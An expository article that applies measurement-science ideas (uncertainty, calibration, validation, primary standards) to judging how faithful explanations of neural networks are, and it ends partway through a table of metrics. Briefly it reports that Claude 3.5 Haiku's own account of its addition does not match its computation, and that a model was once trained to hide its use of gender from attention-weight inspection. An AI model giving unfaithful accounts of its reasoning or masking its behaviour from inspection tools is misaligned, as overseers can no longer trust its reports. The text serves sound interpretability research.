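# How to Measure the Fidelity of a Simplified Explanation to the System It Describes

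## What is being measured, and why there is no answer key

The fidelity of an explanation is how accurately it represents the thing it explains. Almost every useful explanation simplifies, and in most technical fields people can check the simplified account against something better established. For example, they can load the bridge or weigh the object on a calibrated scale. People have no such standard for checking explanations of how an artificial neural network, the kind of system behind today's language models, arrived at its output.

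Faithfulness is the fidelity of an explanation to what a neural network does or computes. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) gives two cases where it matters. A clinician may use an explanation to check whether a model's diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence, and American law requires lenders to tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision.

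### What a network computes

A neural network is a long calculation on lists of numbers. A language model first cuts its input text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers with stored numbers called weights, applies some simple functions, and passes new lists to the next layer. The list at one layer and one token position is called an activation. A neuron is, roughly, a single entry in one of the lists inside a layer. The last layer produces a score for every possible next token, and the model picks its next token according to those scores. Training adjusts the weights automatically until the outputs are good, and nobody writes the steps of the calculation by hand.

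Addition is a convenient small example. Given the text "calc: 36+59=", Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model that Anthropic released in October 2024, answers 95. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how it does this and found two parallel paths. One approximates the sum. Parts of the network that respond to "something near 36 plus something near 60" push the answer towards a number near 92. The other handles only the last digit, like a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Neither traced path carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens.

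### Interventions and ablation

Reading the activations shows which numbers were present. To find out which of them affected the output, researchers use interventions, in which they deliberately change an input or an internal state and watch the output. An ablation is an intervention that removes a part's contribution.

The '6 plus 9' parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku also become active in some citations of journal articles, where the model can work out the publication year from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these parts with '9 plus 9' parts in a citation to volume 36 of a journal, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is good evidence that the parts help set the last digit, because the change appeared in the original model's output.

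The choice of replacement for the old activation makes a large difference. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) lists four options. Zero ablation sets the chosen neurons to zero. Mean ablation sets them to their average over a separate set of prompts. Resampling uses the values the same neurons took on some other prompt, and patching uses their values on one prompt chosen for the purpose.

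Yavuz then tried several of these on the same neurons. Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, answered ten questions about capitals, each with two cities to choose from. Zeroing 12 selected neurons cut the model's margin (the score of the right answer minus the score of the wrong one) by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did nothing. But replacing the selected neurons' values with those from other capital questions had almost no effect. Across questions, their activations typically differed from their mean by only 0.12, against a typical size of 2.53. The answer depended on these neurons staying near their usual level, and Yavuz found no sign that they held anything about Paris in particular. Both measurements are correct, but they test different things. Someone who ran only the zeroing test, even with the random control, would probably have concluded wrongly that these were capital-city neurons.

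### The kinds of explanation

People offer at least five different things as an explanation of a network's output, and all five are possible for 36+59.

The simplest explanation is a list of important inputs, with a score for each token that is presumably high for "36" and "59" and low for "calc". Such a list is a claim about which parts of the input mattered, but it doesn't explain how the network used them.

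A circuit is a subset of the network's parts and connections that, according to the researcher, carries out the behaviour. The two paths above are a simplified drawing of a circuit.

They are also a circuit in a different network. Single neurons tend to take part in many unrelated tasks, which makes them hard to interpret, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute model, a network that imitates part of the original and is easier to interpret. It has 30 million features, units that are mostly inactive and often respond to one recognisable thing, such as a sum ending in 5. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

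A text description of an internal state does not use the dictionary of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to turn an activation into a short English passage, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from that passage alone. A hypothetical passage for the activation at the "=" sign is "simple arithmetic, the answer is in the nineties and ends in 5".

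The last kind of explanation is the model's own account. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, "carried the 1, then added the tens". A chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, also counts.

### Faithful and plausible

As far as anyone can tell, the reply about carrying the 1 describes the method taught in school and is mostly untrue of the calculation that produced the 95. The step "6+9=15" has a rough counterpart in the last-digit path, but the carrying and the column of tens have none, and the reply omits the rough-size path. Lindsey and colleagues suggest a reason: the model learned to *explain* addition by imitating explanations in its training text and learned to *do* addition through a separate process of weight adjustment, so the two need not agree.

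*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process. An explanation can have either without the other, and *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024) describes the two extremes. A copy of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. Readers would find an explanation plausible if it simply repeated how they said they would solve the problem, but it need not reflect how the model solved it.

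Lyu and colleagues recount a less artificial case, in which researchers trained a model to put very little attention weight on words like "he" and "she" while still using gender to make its predictions. Attention weights govern how much information a model moves from one token to another, and people often read them as a list of important inputs. A user who inspected the weights would have judged the model free of bias.

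Usefulness is also a poor guide to fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would contain no information about how the model decides. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats utility as a third quality, to be evaluated separately from the other two.

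Asking people to rate explanations cannot measure faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. For much the same reason, nobody can write a set of correct explanations in advance to grade against.

### Full observability without a reference

Anyone who has a network's weights can repeat its calculation exactly and record every activation. For 36+59, that record is an enormous list of multiplications and additions. An explanation is a different kind of claim, such as that a group of these numbers represents "ends in 5", or that certain connections matter here and the rest can be left out. The record constrains such claims, since intervening on the network can provide evidence against a bad one, but it doesn't contain the right explanation. Except for a few small networks built to a known design, there is no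 independently established explanation to compare with.

Researchers face this problem with every kind of explanation. *DECODE* (2026), which deals with the features of substitute models, describes the available scores as "surrogate signals rather than external references". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not directly check whether a model suspected it was being tested, as their text descriptions indicated, because a model's beliefs are not observable even when its activations are. Even the conclusion about the carried 1 rests on comparing one explanation with another. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of the mechanism. The untraced remainder is unlikely to contain a carrying step, but the tracing alone does not rule one out.

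A thorough search for the right explanation of a network can turn up thousands of candidates. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a standalone network and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they then looked for consistent ways to read its neurons as logic gates and found about 536 on average, or some 45,500 explanations in all.

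They also searched in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for places in the network that behave like the algorithm's intermediate steps under intervention. They tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including at least one for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000.

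How far this applies to large models is debatable. A circuit that computes XOR in isolation may not be the part the network relies on, so a stricter test would remove some of the 85. Networks trained on several tasks at once also had fewer competing explanations. But the 159 matches had already passed an intervention test, and Yavuz reports something similar in ordinary language models. In questions that take two steps to answer, patching 12 neurons often made the model stop at the intermediate step. Among the questions where this worked, two non-overlapping subsets of the 12 could each produce the effect alone in 3 of 10 cases for one model, 7 of 10 for another and 7 of 8 for a third. Méloux and colleagues allow that several explanations may be acceptable, so long as each predicts and controls the behaviour. On that view, anyone reporting a score has to state what the explanation is good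 for, because it can't be assumed to be the only valid one.

### Outputs, causes and readability

Three properties are easy to run together when someone reports that an explanation "matches" a network.

A simplified explanation may match the system's outputs. This is the easiest property to check, but it doesn't establish the mechanism. Lyu and colleagues give the example of sorting algorithms, which all return the same sorted list but produce it in different ways. The rule "add the two numbers" predicts 95 but doesn't include rough sizes or last digits. Neural networks also differ in this way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examined networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 8+6 is 2. Some of them treat numbers as angles on a circle and add the angles. Others, with a very similar design, use the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle.

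An explanation may match the system's internal causes. Finding information in an activation doesn't show that the network uses it. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) uses this distinction to separate observational from causal methods, and Lyu and colleagues cite language models that encode the tense and number of words even where these have no bearing on the task. Text descriptions can have a related problem. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence may contain enough to identify an activation while misdescribing what the activation does. "The moment just after the equals sign in 36+59" might well be enough to rebuild the activation without explaining what it does.

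Whether two mechanisms count as the same also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) re-examined the two kinds of network and concluded that, despite their low-level differences, both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. An explanation at that level would be faithful to both kinds of network, while one that mentioned angles or midpoints would be faithful to at most one.

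Or the explanation may only be readable. Readability depends as much on the reader as on the explanation, and it is not evidence for either of the other two.

### What simplification costs

An explanation short enough to read will normally be wrong somewhere, and for outputs this can be proved. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) measures the complexity $K(f)$ of a model $f$ as the length of the shortest program that computes it, and treats an explanation as a simpler function $g$. If $K(g) < K(f)$, then $g$ and $f$ must differ on some input. If they agreed everywhere, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not be greater than $K(g)$. The theorem does not establish where they disagree or whether the disagreement matters. Rao also shows that an explanation confined to a limited range of inputs can be much simpler and still accurate there.

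Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, bring in how well the model performs. Suppose an explanation $e$ is complete enough for a program to calculate from it the probability $P(Y\mid X)$ that the model gives to each output $Y$ for an input $X$. Then, leaving aside small terms,

$$|e| + \mathbb{E}[-\log P(Y\mid X)] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[C(Y\mid X)].$$

Here $|e|$ is the length of the explanation, the middle term is small when the model predicts correct outputs well, and $C(Y\mid X)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces the correct output from the input. This holds because the explanation can be used to compress the data. Given the explanation, one can encode each correct output in about $-\log P(Y\mid X)$ symbols, and the explanation and code together cannot be shorter than the shortest program. So in a complex environment, a complete explanation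 of a good model cannot be short. Suzuki and Wang conclude that AI governance should assume incomplete faithfulness from the start.

The inequality is a weak constraint when outputs are short. For two-digit sums it allows a very brief explanation, and "add the two numbers" would exactly describe the outputs of any network that never made a mistake, though it would omit the mechanism. Both results concern a model's outputs, but an explanation of how the model produces them also has to leave things out. Lindsey and colleagues prune their graphs, group related features by hand, and warn that even the unpruned graphs simplify the model.

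Jacovi and Goldberg argued in 2020 that if every explanation is an approximation, someone can always find a counterexample, so showing that a method is "not faithful" teaches very little. They called instead for measuring degrees of faithfulness for a particular model and task, or a particular region of inputs, so that people could say when an explanation is faithful enough to use.

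## How measurement science establishes accuracy, with and without a reference

Metrologists normally check an instrument against a more accurate one. That one has errors too, so they check it against a still more accurate one, and so on until no better instrument exists. The people who run the world's best clocks have no better clock to compare them with, but they can still give a well-supported estimate of how large their clocks' errors might be. Explanations of neural networks also have no established reference, so the methods used to assess the best instruments are at least as relevant to them as the usual comparison with a better one.

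The usual definitions come from the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), which eight international organisations maintain through the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM). The committee published the third edition in 2008 and reissued it with minor corrections as JCGM (2012).

### The terms, with one thermometer

Suppose a technician is checking a cheap digital thermometer that will later monitor a bath of warm water. (All the numbers here are invented.)

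The measurand is the "quantity intended to be measured". "The temperature of the bath" is too vague, because the water is warmer near the heater than at the edge, so the technician specifies the temperature at the centre of the stirred bath at the moment of reading. The third edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology added the word "intended" to the definition. The commentary *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* points out that this obliges people to decide what they are going to measure and to state it at the start of any publication.

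The quantity measured can differ from the measurand. In one of JCGM's examples, the measurand is the length of a steel rod at 20 °C, but the room is at 23 °C, so the rod is slightly longer than it would be at 20 °C and the result needs a correction. The instrument can also cause the difference, as when a voltmeter draws enough current from a battery to lower the battery's voltage.

A true value is any value consistent with the definition of the measurand. In practice nobody can know it, and there may be more than one. "The centre of the bath" doesn't specify how large the centre is, so if the water temperature varies slightly across it, a small range of temperatures fits the definition. This creates what the VIM calls definitional uncertainty, the practical minimum uncertainty for any measurement of that measurand, however good the thermometer. A more detailed definition may reduce it.

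Since true values cannot be known exactly, the technician needs a reference value, a value with a known uncertainty that is used for comparison. A high-quality thermometer placed beside the cheap one reads 37.00 °C, with an uncertainty of 0.02 °C. Five readings from the cheap one are 37.42, 37.38, 37.41, 37.39 and 37.40 °C.

Precision is how closely repeated readings agree with one another. People usually express it as a standard deviation, which is 0.016 °C here. Trueness is how closely the average of the readings, ideally of infinitely many, agrees with the reference value. The average of these five is 37.40 °C, so the thermometer has an estimated systematic error, or bias, of 0.40 °C. Accuracy is how close a single measured value is to a true value, and both poor precision and poor trueness reduce it. This thermometer is precise but inaccurate, and a thousand more readings from it would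 not have revealed the bias without a reference value.

JCGM treats accuracy as a matter of degree, without a numerical value. One measurement is more accurate than another if its error is smaller. Numerical values describe the error, bias or standard deviation instead. Precision depends on what stays fixed between readings. Repeatability is precision when the instrument, operator and place stay the same over a short time, while reproducibility is precision when they differ. A thermometer could easily have good repeatability but poor reproducibility.

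Calibration has two steps. The technician first compares the two thermometers at several temperatures and draws up a table that relates the cheap one's readings to the reference values. The technician then uses the table to correct later readings, converting 38.40 on the cheap thermometer to 38.00. JCGM notes that people often think of the comparison alone as calibration. Calibration differs from adjustment because it leaves the cheap thermometer reading 0.40 too high.

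The 38.00 still needs an uncertainty, the spread of values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand. The technician estimates 0.016 °C from the scatter of the readings, 0.02 °C from the reference thermometer's certificate, and 0.02 °C from the temperature difference between the two thermometers' locations. Independent uncertainties are combined by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which gives about 0.03 °C. A written list of these components and how they combine is called an uncertainty budget. The VIM distinguishes Type A evaluations, which use statistics on repeated measurements, from Type B evaluations, which use anything else, such as certificates, published values or experience.

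The certificate's 0.02 comes from an earlier calibration, perhaps at a national laboratory, which relied on one before that. A result is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference, with each link contributing to the uncertainty. The uncertainty can only grow along the chain. JCGM warns that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for its purpose, and that someone may have made a mistake along the way.

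### The fourth edition and the dispute over uncertainty

A fourth edition of the VIM is close to completion, but for now the third is still the one to cite. The JCGM decided in January 2026 to send the final draft to its member organisations for a vote, according to the minutes of its *28th Meeting* (2026). The draft's entry in a standards catalogue, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, gives the voting period as 21 April to 14 July 2026. No published edition had appeared in public records by early December, and *JCGM-WG2:VIM* (2026), from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), lists a meeting of the responsible working group for 7 to 11 December.

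The hardest disagreement during the revision was over what "measurement uncertainty" means. The third edition defines it as a number, such as a standard deviation, that describes the spread of the values people attribute to the measurand, given the information they used. BIPM (2025) announced a proposal to define it instead as "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement".

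Bich (2025), in *Measurement uncertainty*, gives two reasons for the change. The old wording is confusingly close to the definition of standard uncertainty, which is uncertainty expressed as a standard deviation. It is also too narrow for modern measurements that involve several quantities at once, Bayesian inference or AI. *Measurement uncertainty redefined* traces the new wording, which predates the dispute, to a 2015 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and before that to a British beginner's guide of 1999.

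Mari, Brown and colleagues (2025) argue against the new definition in *What is measurement uncertainty?*. They object that doubt is a state of mind, and that metrologists have no use for budgets that list doubts instead of standard deviations. They also object to invoking a true value, which nobody knows, when the older definition refers only to values that people attribute to the measurand. Finally, they argue that "the" true value implies there is only one, whereas most everyday measurands have some definitional uncertainty. They agree that the old definition is too narrow, but would rather widen it than replace it.

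About 900 people attended a public webinar on the question in July 2025. About 450 responded to a poll. Two-thirds of them favoured the new definition, but half also said they needed more justification before forming an opinion. Before the webinar, JCGM had described the wording as agreed between its two working groups, but according to the January minutes they were unable to agree. The working group kept the old definition in the draft, and JCGM decided to defer substantive technical comments to a later edition.

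The choice would change little in most laboratories, because supporters of the new definition also describe doubt with a probability distribution and summarise it with a standard deviation. The objection about single true values matters more for explanations, because the question "How faithful is this circuit?" doesn't specify which inputs or interventions count, and several answers may fit it equally well.

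### Checking a simplified model against a reference

A common engineering method for measuring how well a simplified model represents a real system comes from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME). It is set out in the *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), usually called V&V 20. Coleman's *An Overview of ASME V&V 20* traces the method to a US Navy research programme that ran from 1996 to 2000 to find out whether engineers could rely on flow simulations when designing the next generation of ships. The programme tested model ships in three towing tanks in the United States and Italy.

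Let $S$ be the simulation's result for some quantity and $D$ the measured value of the same quantity. The comparison error is

$$E = S - D.$$

Both numbers differ from the truth. The simulation has an error $\delta_{\text{model}}$ from its simplifying assumptions, an error $\delta_{\text{input}}$ from incorrect inputs, and an error $\delta_{\text{num}}$ from solving the equations approximately on a computer. The measurement has an error $\delta_D$. Subtracting one result from the other cancels the unknown true value:

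$$E = \delta_{\text{model}} + \delta_{\text{input}} + \delta_{\text{num}} - \delta_D.$$

Engineers want to know $\delta_{\text{model}}$. They can't calculate the other three errors, but they can estimate an uncertainty for each. If the three are independent, they combine into the validation uncertainty

$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{u_{\text{num}}^2 + u_{\text{input}}^2 + u_D^2},$$

and the modelling error probably lies in the interval $E \pm u_{\text{val}}$.

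An invented case shows how this works. A simplified model treats a brake disc as a uniform lump of metal and predicts that it will reach 102.0 °C after a certain stop. A thermometer on a real disc gives 100.0 °C. The engineers rerun the simulation with smaller time steps and estimate a numerical uncertainty of 0.5. The friction heat is uncertain by 5 watts, and each extra watt raises the prediction by 0.2 °C, so the input uncertainty is 1.0. The uncertainty of the thermometer reading is 0.8. Then $E = 2.0$ and

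$$u_{\text{val}} = \sqrt{0.5^2 + 1.0^2 + 0.8^2} = \sqrt{1.89} \approx 1.4.$$

The interval $E \pm u_{\text{val}}$ runs from 0.6 to 3.4 °C, which suggests that the model's predicted temperatures are too high, but it is only a one-standard-deviation interval. For 95% confidence, if the combined errors follow a normal distribution, the engineers multiply $u_{\text{val}}$ by about 1.96, which widens the interval to −0.7 to 4.7 °C. The model might therefore have no error at this point, or its prediction might be nearly 5 °C too high.

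Coleman gives a rougher interpretation that assumes no particular distribution. If $E$ is much larger than $u_{\text{val}}$, the modelling error is probably about equal to $E$. If $E$ is no larger than $u_{\text{val}}$, the modelling error is probably about the same size as the other errors or smaller, and the comparison cannot isolate it. The brake disc result falls between these two cases.

An uncertain reference makes a model's errors harder to detect. If the thermometer's uncertainty were 10 °C instead of 0.8 °C, $u_{\text{val}}$ would be about 10.1 °C, and a difference of 2.0 °C would look negligible even though the model was no better. Reports that a model "agrees with the data" therefore mean little unless they also give the uncertainty of the comparison.

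The formula also holds only if the errors are independent. Suppose the simulation starts from a disc temperature measured with the same thermometer that later supplies $D$. If the thermometer reads too high, it raises both $S$ and $D$, and part of the error cancels out of $E$. V&V 20 has a longer formula for such cases. Coleman describes another case, in which two temperature sensors share errors because technicians calibrated them against the same standard.

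### Accuracy for a stated use

The brake-disc result applies to one temperature after one kind of stop. V&V 20 has the same limit, since it quantifies accuracy for a specified variable at a specified point, when the simulation reproduces the conditions of the experiment. A newer companion standard, which ASME (2026) lists as VVUQ 20.1, combines comparisons at several points or of several variables into an overall assessment, but that assessment still covers only the measured points.

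ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) distinguishes the validation domain, the conditions in which the model has been compared with data, from the intended-use domain, the conditions in which people will rely on it. Its example is a city traffic model. Planners who want to use the model to decide whether to build roads should check it against rush-hour data, because a good match on a quiet Sunday morning would be little help. When the intended use extends beyond the validation domain, the model has to extrapolate, and its error may differ from the error measured in validation.

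How much error is acceptable also depends on the use. An error of up to 4.7 °C hardly matters for deciding whether the disc stays below 150 °C, but it matters a great deal if a nearby seal fails at 103 °C. So nobody can validate the brake-disc model without first specifying the decision, the conditions and the largest tolerable error.

The VIM defines verification as objective evidence that something meets specified requirements, and validation as verification against requirements that are adequate for an intended use. JCGM gives the example of a procedure for measuring nitrogen in water, which may need separate validation before anyone uses it on human blood serum. Engineers use the words a little differently. They verify that the computer solves the model's equations correctly, and they validate the model for a particular use by comparing it with the world.

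According to ASME's summary, VVUQ 40, the standard for medical-device models, bases the credibility a model needs on how heavily a decision relies on it and what would happen if that decision were wrong. A model may be accurate enough for choosing which of two designs to test first, but far too rough to replace the test.

### Clocks with nothing better to compare against

V&V 20 requires a value of $D$, and every calibration likewise requires a reference value. Primary standards are at the top of the calibration chain, and laboratories establish them without calibrating them against another standard for the same kind of quantity. This is sometimes easy. For example, a laboratory can find the volume of water that a 50 ml pipette delivers by weighing a beaker before and after the pipette empties into it, then dividing the difference by the density of water at that temperature. This requires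 standards for mass and temperature, but not a more accurate pipette.

Accuracy is harder to establish for time, and *How Accurate Is the Standard Second?* (Tal, 2011) examines how metrologists do it. By definition, a second is 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in the caesium-133 atom. The definition refers to an atom at rest, at absolute zero and free from outside disturbance. No laboratory has such an atom, so every real caesium clock departs from the definition, and there is no perfect clock against which to measure the difference.

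Metrologists therefore use physics to calculate the departures. They draw up an uncertainty budget that lists each known effect, such as magnetic fields, heat radiation from the walls, collisions between atoms and the clock's height above sea level, and they calculate a correction and an uncertainty for each. Height matters because gravity slows a clock less the higher it is. In Boulder, Colorado, about 1,650 metres up, the shift is about 1.8 parts in $10^{13}$, hundreds of times larger than the uncertainty that remains in a good caesium clock after all corrections. Metrologists can remove nearly all of this shift because the theory of gravity predicts it well and they can measure the height.

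If nobody has thought of an effect, the uncertainty budget will omit it and the total uncertainty will be too small. Metrologists therefore also compare clocks of different designs in different places to test whether their models have missed an effect. Tal argues that the stated uncertainties are adequate when both the clocks agree to within those uncertainties and the uncertainties come from a sound model of each clock. The models are needed because a laboratory could otherwise make any set of clocks "agree" by claiming enormous uncertainties.

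### Regnault's thermometers

Unlike the clockmakers, who have good theories of their instruments, the French physicist Victor Regnault had no comparable theory of thermometers in the 1840s. *Inventing Temperature* (Chang, 2004) describes how he managed without one.

Checking the accuracy of a mercury thermometer was circular. The thermometer converts the expansion of mercury into a temperature, and people had assumed that mercury expands evenly as it warms. Testing that assumption would mean measuring the expansion at several known temperatures, which requires a thermometer that one already trusts. Makers could mark the freezing and boiling points of water on any thermometer, but they had no independent check on the readings between or beyond those points.

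Regnault tested thermometers without deciding first which one was correct. He assumed only that a body has one temperature at a given place and time. If two thermometers of the same type disagree in the same bath, at least one must be wrong, and the type is unreliable unless somebody can explain the difference. He therefore required thermometers of the same type to agree, and called this comparability.

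Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass, all marked at the same fixed points. Above 300 °C they disagreed by several degrees, because different kinds of glass expand differently. Readings from air thermometers, which use the pressure or volume of trapped air, stayed much closer together when he varied the density of the air, so he chose them for his precise work.

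Regnault's test could rule out a type of thermometer, but a type that passed could still be wrong. All the air thermometers could have deviated from the real temperature in the same way, and to a small extent they did. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used thermodynamics to define temperature independently of any particular substance. His experiments with James Joule then made it possible to estimate how far real gases depart from the ideal behaviour that an air thermometer assumes. Comparing air thermometers with each other could not have provided that correction, because it required a separate theory.

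### Agreement between laboratories and shared errors

Laboratories still use a version of Regnault's test, in which several of them independently measure the same object, or samples of the same material, and compare the results. When the results disagree by more than their uncertainties allow, the participants look for the cause, and sometimes they find an effect that was missing from an uncertainty budget. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology* suggests that stated uncertainties are often too small because people omit a component, which would explain why so many supposedly equivalent results don't match.

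The VIM defines two results as compatible if their difference is smaller than a chosen multiple, often 2, of the standard uncertainty *of that difference*. Suppose one laboratory measures an object's temperature as 20.13 °C and another measures it as 20.02 °C, each with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 °C. If their errors are independent, the standard uncertainty of the difference is $\sqrt{0.05^2 + 0.05^2} \approx 0.07$ °C. Twice that is 0.14 °C, so the two results, which differ by 0.11 °C, are compatible.

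Now suppose that both laboratories calibrated their thermometers against the same reference, which contributes 0.04 to each uncertainty of 0.05. Each laboratory's other sources together contribute 0.03, since $0.03^2 + 0.04^2 = 0.05^2$. An error in the shared reference shifts both results equally and cancels when we subtract them. The uncertainty of the difference is now $\sqrt{0.03^2 + 0.03^2} \approx 0.04$. Twice that is about 0.08, so the same difference of 0.11 is now a sign that something is wrong.

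The shared error, which cancels when the two results are compared, is the bigger problem. Even perfect agreement between the two laboratories would not reveal an error in their common reference. Adding ten more laboratories that used the same reference would not reveal it either, though the average of all twelve results would look very precise. To test for the shared error, they would need a laboratory that used a different reference or measured temperature on a different principle, and even then the two methods might share an unnoticed assumption.

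Agreement is therefore stronger evidence of accuracy when the methods are expected to go wrong in different ways, and counting how many methods agree doesn't capture this. Two caesium clocks of the same design, run by people who trained together and use the same table of corrections, provide a weaker check than two clocks of different designs.

### What carries over to explanations

Nearly all of this applies to a network's outputs, and the reference is better than most engineers get. Let $S$ be the output that an explanation predicts and $D$ the output the network actually gives. Anyone with the weights can run the network again, so $u_D$ is close to zero, apart from rounding and any randomness the user adds when sampling words. The same is true when an explanation predicts the result of an intervention, because a researcher can carry out the intervention and compare.

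There is no reference for the further claim that a particular mechanism produced those outputs. Mechanisms also can't be subtracted from one another. JCGM excludes nominal properties from measurement because they have no magnitude, and its examples include the sequence of amino acids in a protein. A circuit is more like such a sequence than like a temperature, so $E = S - D$ is undefined for a proposed circuit and the real one. Researchers have to choose a procedure that turns the comparison into a number.

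The VIM classifies Rockwell hardness as an ordinal quantity, defined by an agreed procedure, and JCGM notes that differences and ratios of ordinal quantities have no physical meaning. Faithfulness scores are probably best read the same way unless there is evidence that their differences or ratios are meaningful. If one circuit scores 0.9 and another 0.6 on the same test, the first did better on that test, but "50% more faithful" has no clear meaning. The percentage drop in answer margin that Yavuz reported is a valid ratio of margins, but treating it as an amount of faithfulness requires a further argument.

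The rule about stating the measurand applies fully to explanations. Yavuz's zeroing and replacement tests gave very different results for the same neurons, but a metrologist would not call either result an error, because the two tests have different measurands. Reporting only "the faithfulness of the circuit" leaves the measurand undefined, no matter how many prompts are tested.

Interventions, like voltmeters, disturb what they measure. The neurons that Yavuz zeroed rarely move far from their usual level, so setting them to zero puts the network in a state it may never enter on its own. An engineer can correct a battery's voltage reading using the known resistances of the battery and the voltmeter, but there is no general formula for removing the disturbance that an ablation causes.

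For the same reason, an uncertainty budget carries over only in part. Someone scoring an explanation can list the prompts, the replacement values, the random starting point of any training and the labeller's judgement, then vary each one and report the spread. But this is mostly Type A evaluation, and like the five thermometer readings it gives precision without trueness. The clockmakers can calculate how much a magnetic field shifts caesium's frequency, but no comparable theory gives the size of the error that a substitute model introduces into an explanation. The nearest equivalent to a reference thermometer is a network whose workings are known because somebody built them in, and a score calibrated on it may not hold for an ordinary network.

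Regnault's test works best in its original form, on several instruments of the same type. If a circuit-finding method returns a different circuit for each random seed, users can't rely on any one run to have found *the* circuit. The test is harder to apply across methods, because Regnault assumed that a body has only one temperature. A network's behaviour may have several acceptable explanations, as Méloux and colleagues' results on tiny networks suggest, so two different explanations don't necessarily contradict each other. Before counting a difference against either method, a researcher has to show that the explanations make incompatible claims about the same thing.

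Agreement between two methods calls for at least as much caution as agreement between two thermometers, because the methods may share a source of error. Both may use zero ablation, the same substitute model or the same narrow set of prompts. Similarly, two language models asked how they added 36 and 59 might both describe carrying the 1 because they learned from the same kind of textbook. Their agreement would be very weak evidence of how either model calculated the sum.

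The requirement of a stated use also applies to explanations. Passing a test on two-digit sums does not validate a circuit for three-digit sums, so any certificate for it would have to specify which sums it covers. The tolerable error also depends on the decision. A developer choosing which neurons to examine next can accept an explanation that is often wrong, because a bad lead wastes only an afternoon. A doctor who relies on an explanation to decide whether to trust a diagnosis needs to know how often it is wrong for patients like the one being diagnosed.

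## Scoring explanations that name the important inputs

Lists of important inputs are the easiest explanations to test, because anyone who can run a model can change its input and see how the output changes. Such a list can be an attribution, which scores each input's importance, or a rationale, which names some of the inputs without scoring them. People often turn an attribution into a rationale by keeping only the inputs with the highest scores.

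Before testing a list of important inputs, someone has to decide what it means. Suppose a model classifies a film review as negative, and the rationale is the words "dull" and "overlong". This may mean that the model would be less confident without them, or that those two words alone would have produced the same verdict. If the review also contains "tedious" and "lifeless", then "dull" and "overlong" could easily be enough for the verdict without being necessary. Shanklin and colleagues point out that attributions are just as ambiguous. The numbers can be predictions of how far the output will move when each input changes, or only a ranking of the inputs.

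### The faithfulness functional

Shanklin and colleagues break the scoring of such a list into three choices, which together make up a faithfulness specification. The evaluator chooses the comparisons (the altered inputs on which to run the model), an assessment rule for what counts as a good result in each comparison, and an aggregation that combines the results into one number. As a formula, which they call the faithfulness functional, this is

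$$\text{Faith}_{\Sigma}(e;x,s)=\mathcal{A}_{\omega\sim\nu}\big[\ell(\omega;s)\big].$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $x$ is the original input, and $s$ is the model's score for the output being explained, such as the probability of "negative". The evaluator draws each comparison $\omega$ from a distribution $\nu$, assesses it with the rule $\ell$, and combines the assessments with $\mathcal{A}$, which is usually an average. $\Sigma$ stands for the choices of $\nu$, $\ell$ and $\mathcal{A}$ together.

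The formula has two conditions. The comparisons may depend on the explanation but not on the model's responses, so nobody can pick altered inputs for the results they give. The assessment may use only the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published metrics to meet these conditions, and each still ranks explanations exactly as it did before. The table shows four of them, along with deletion, which the researchers treat the same way.

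| Metric | Altered inputs | Good result | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | The attribution predicts the change in the model's score | Average |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the named features | The score falls a long way | None (one comparison) |
| Sufficiency | The named features alone | The score stays high | None (one comparison) |
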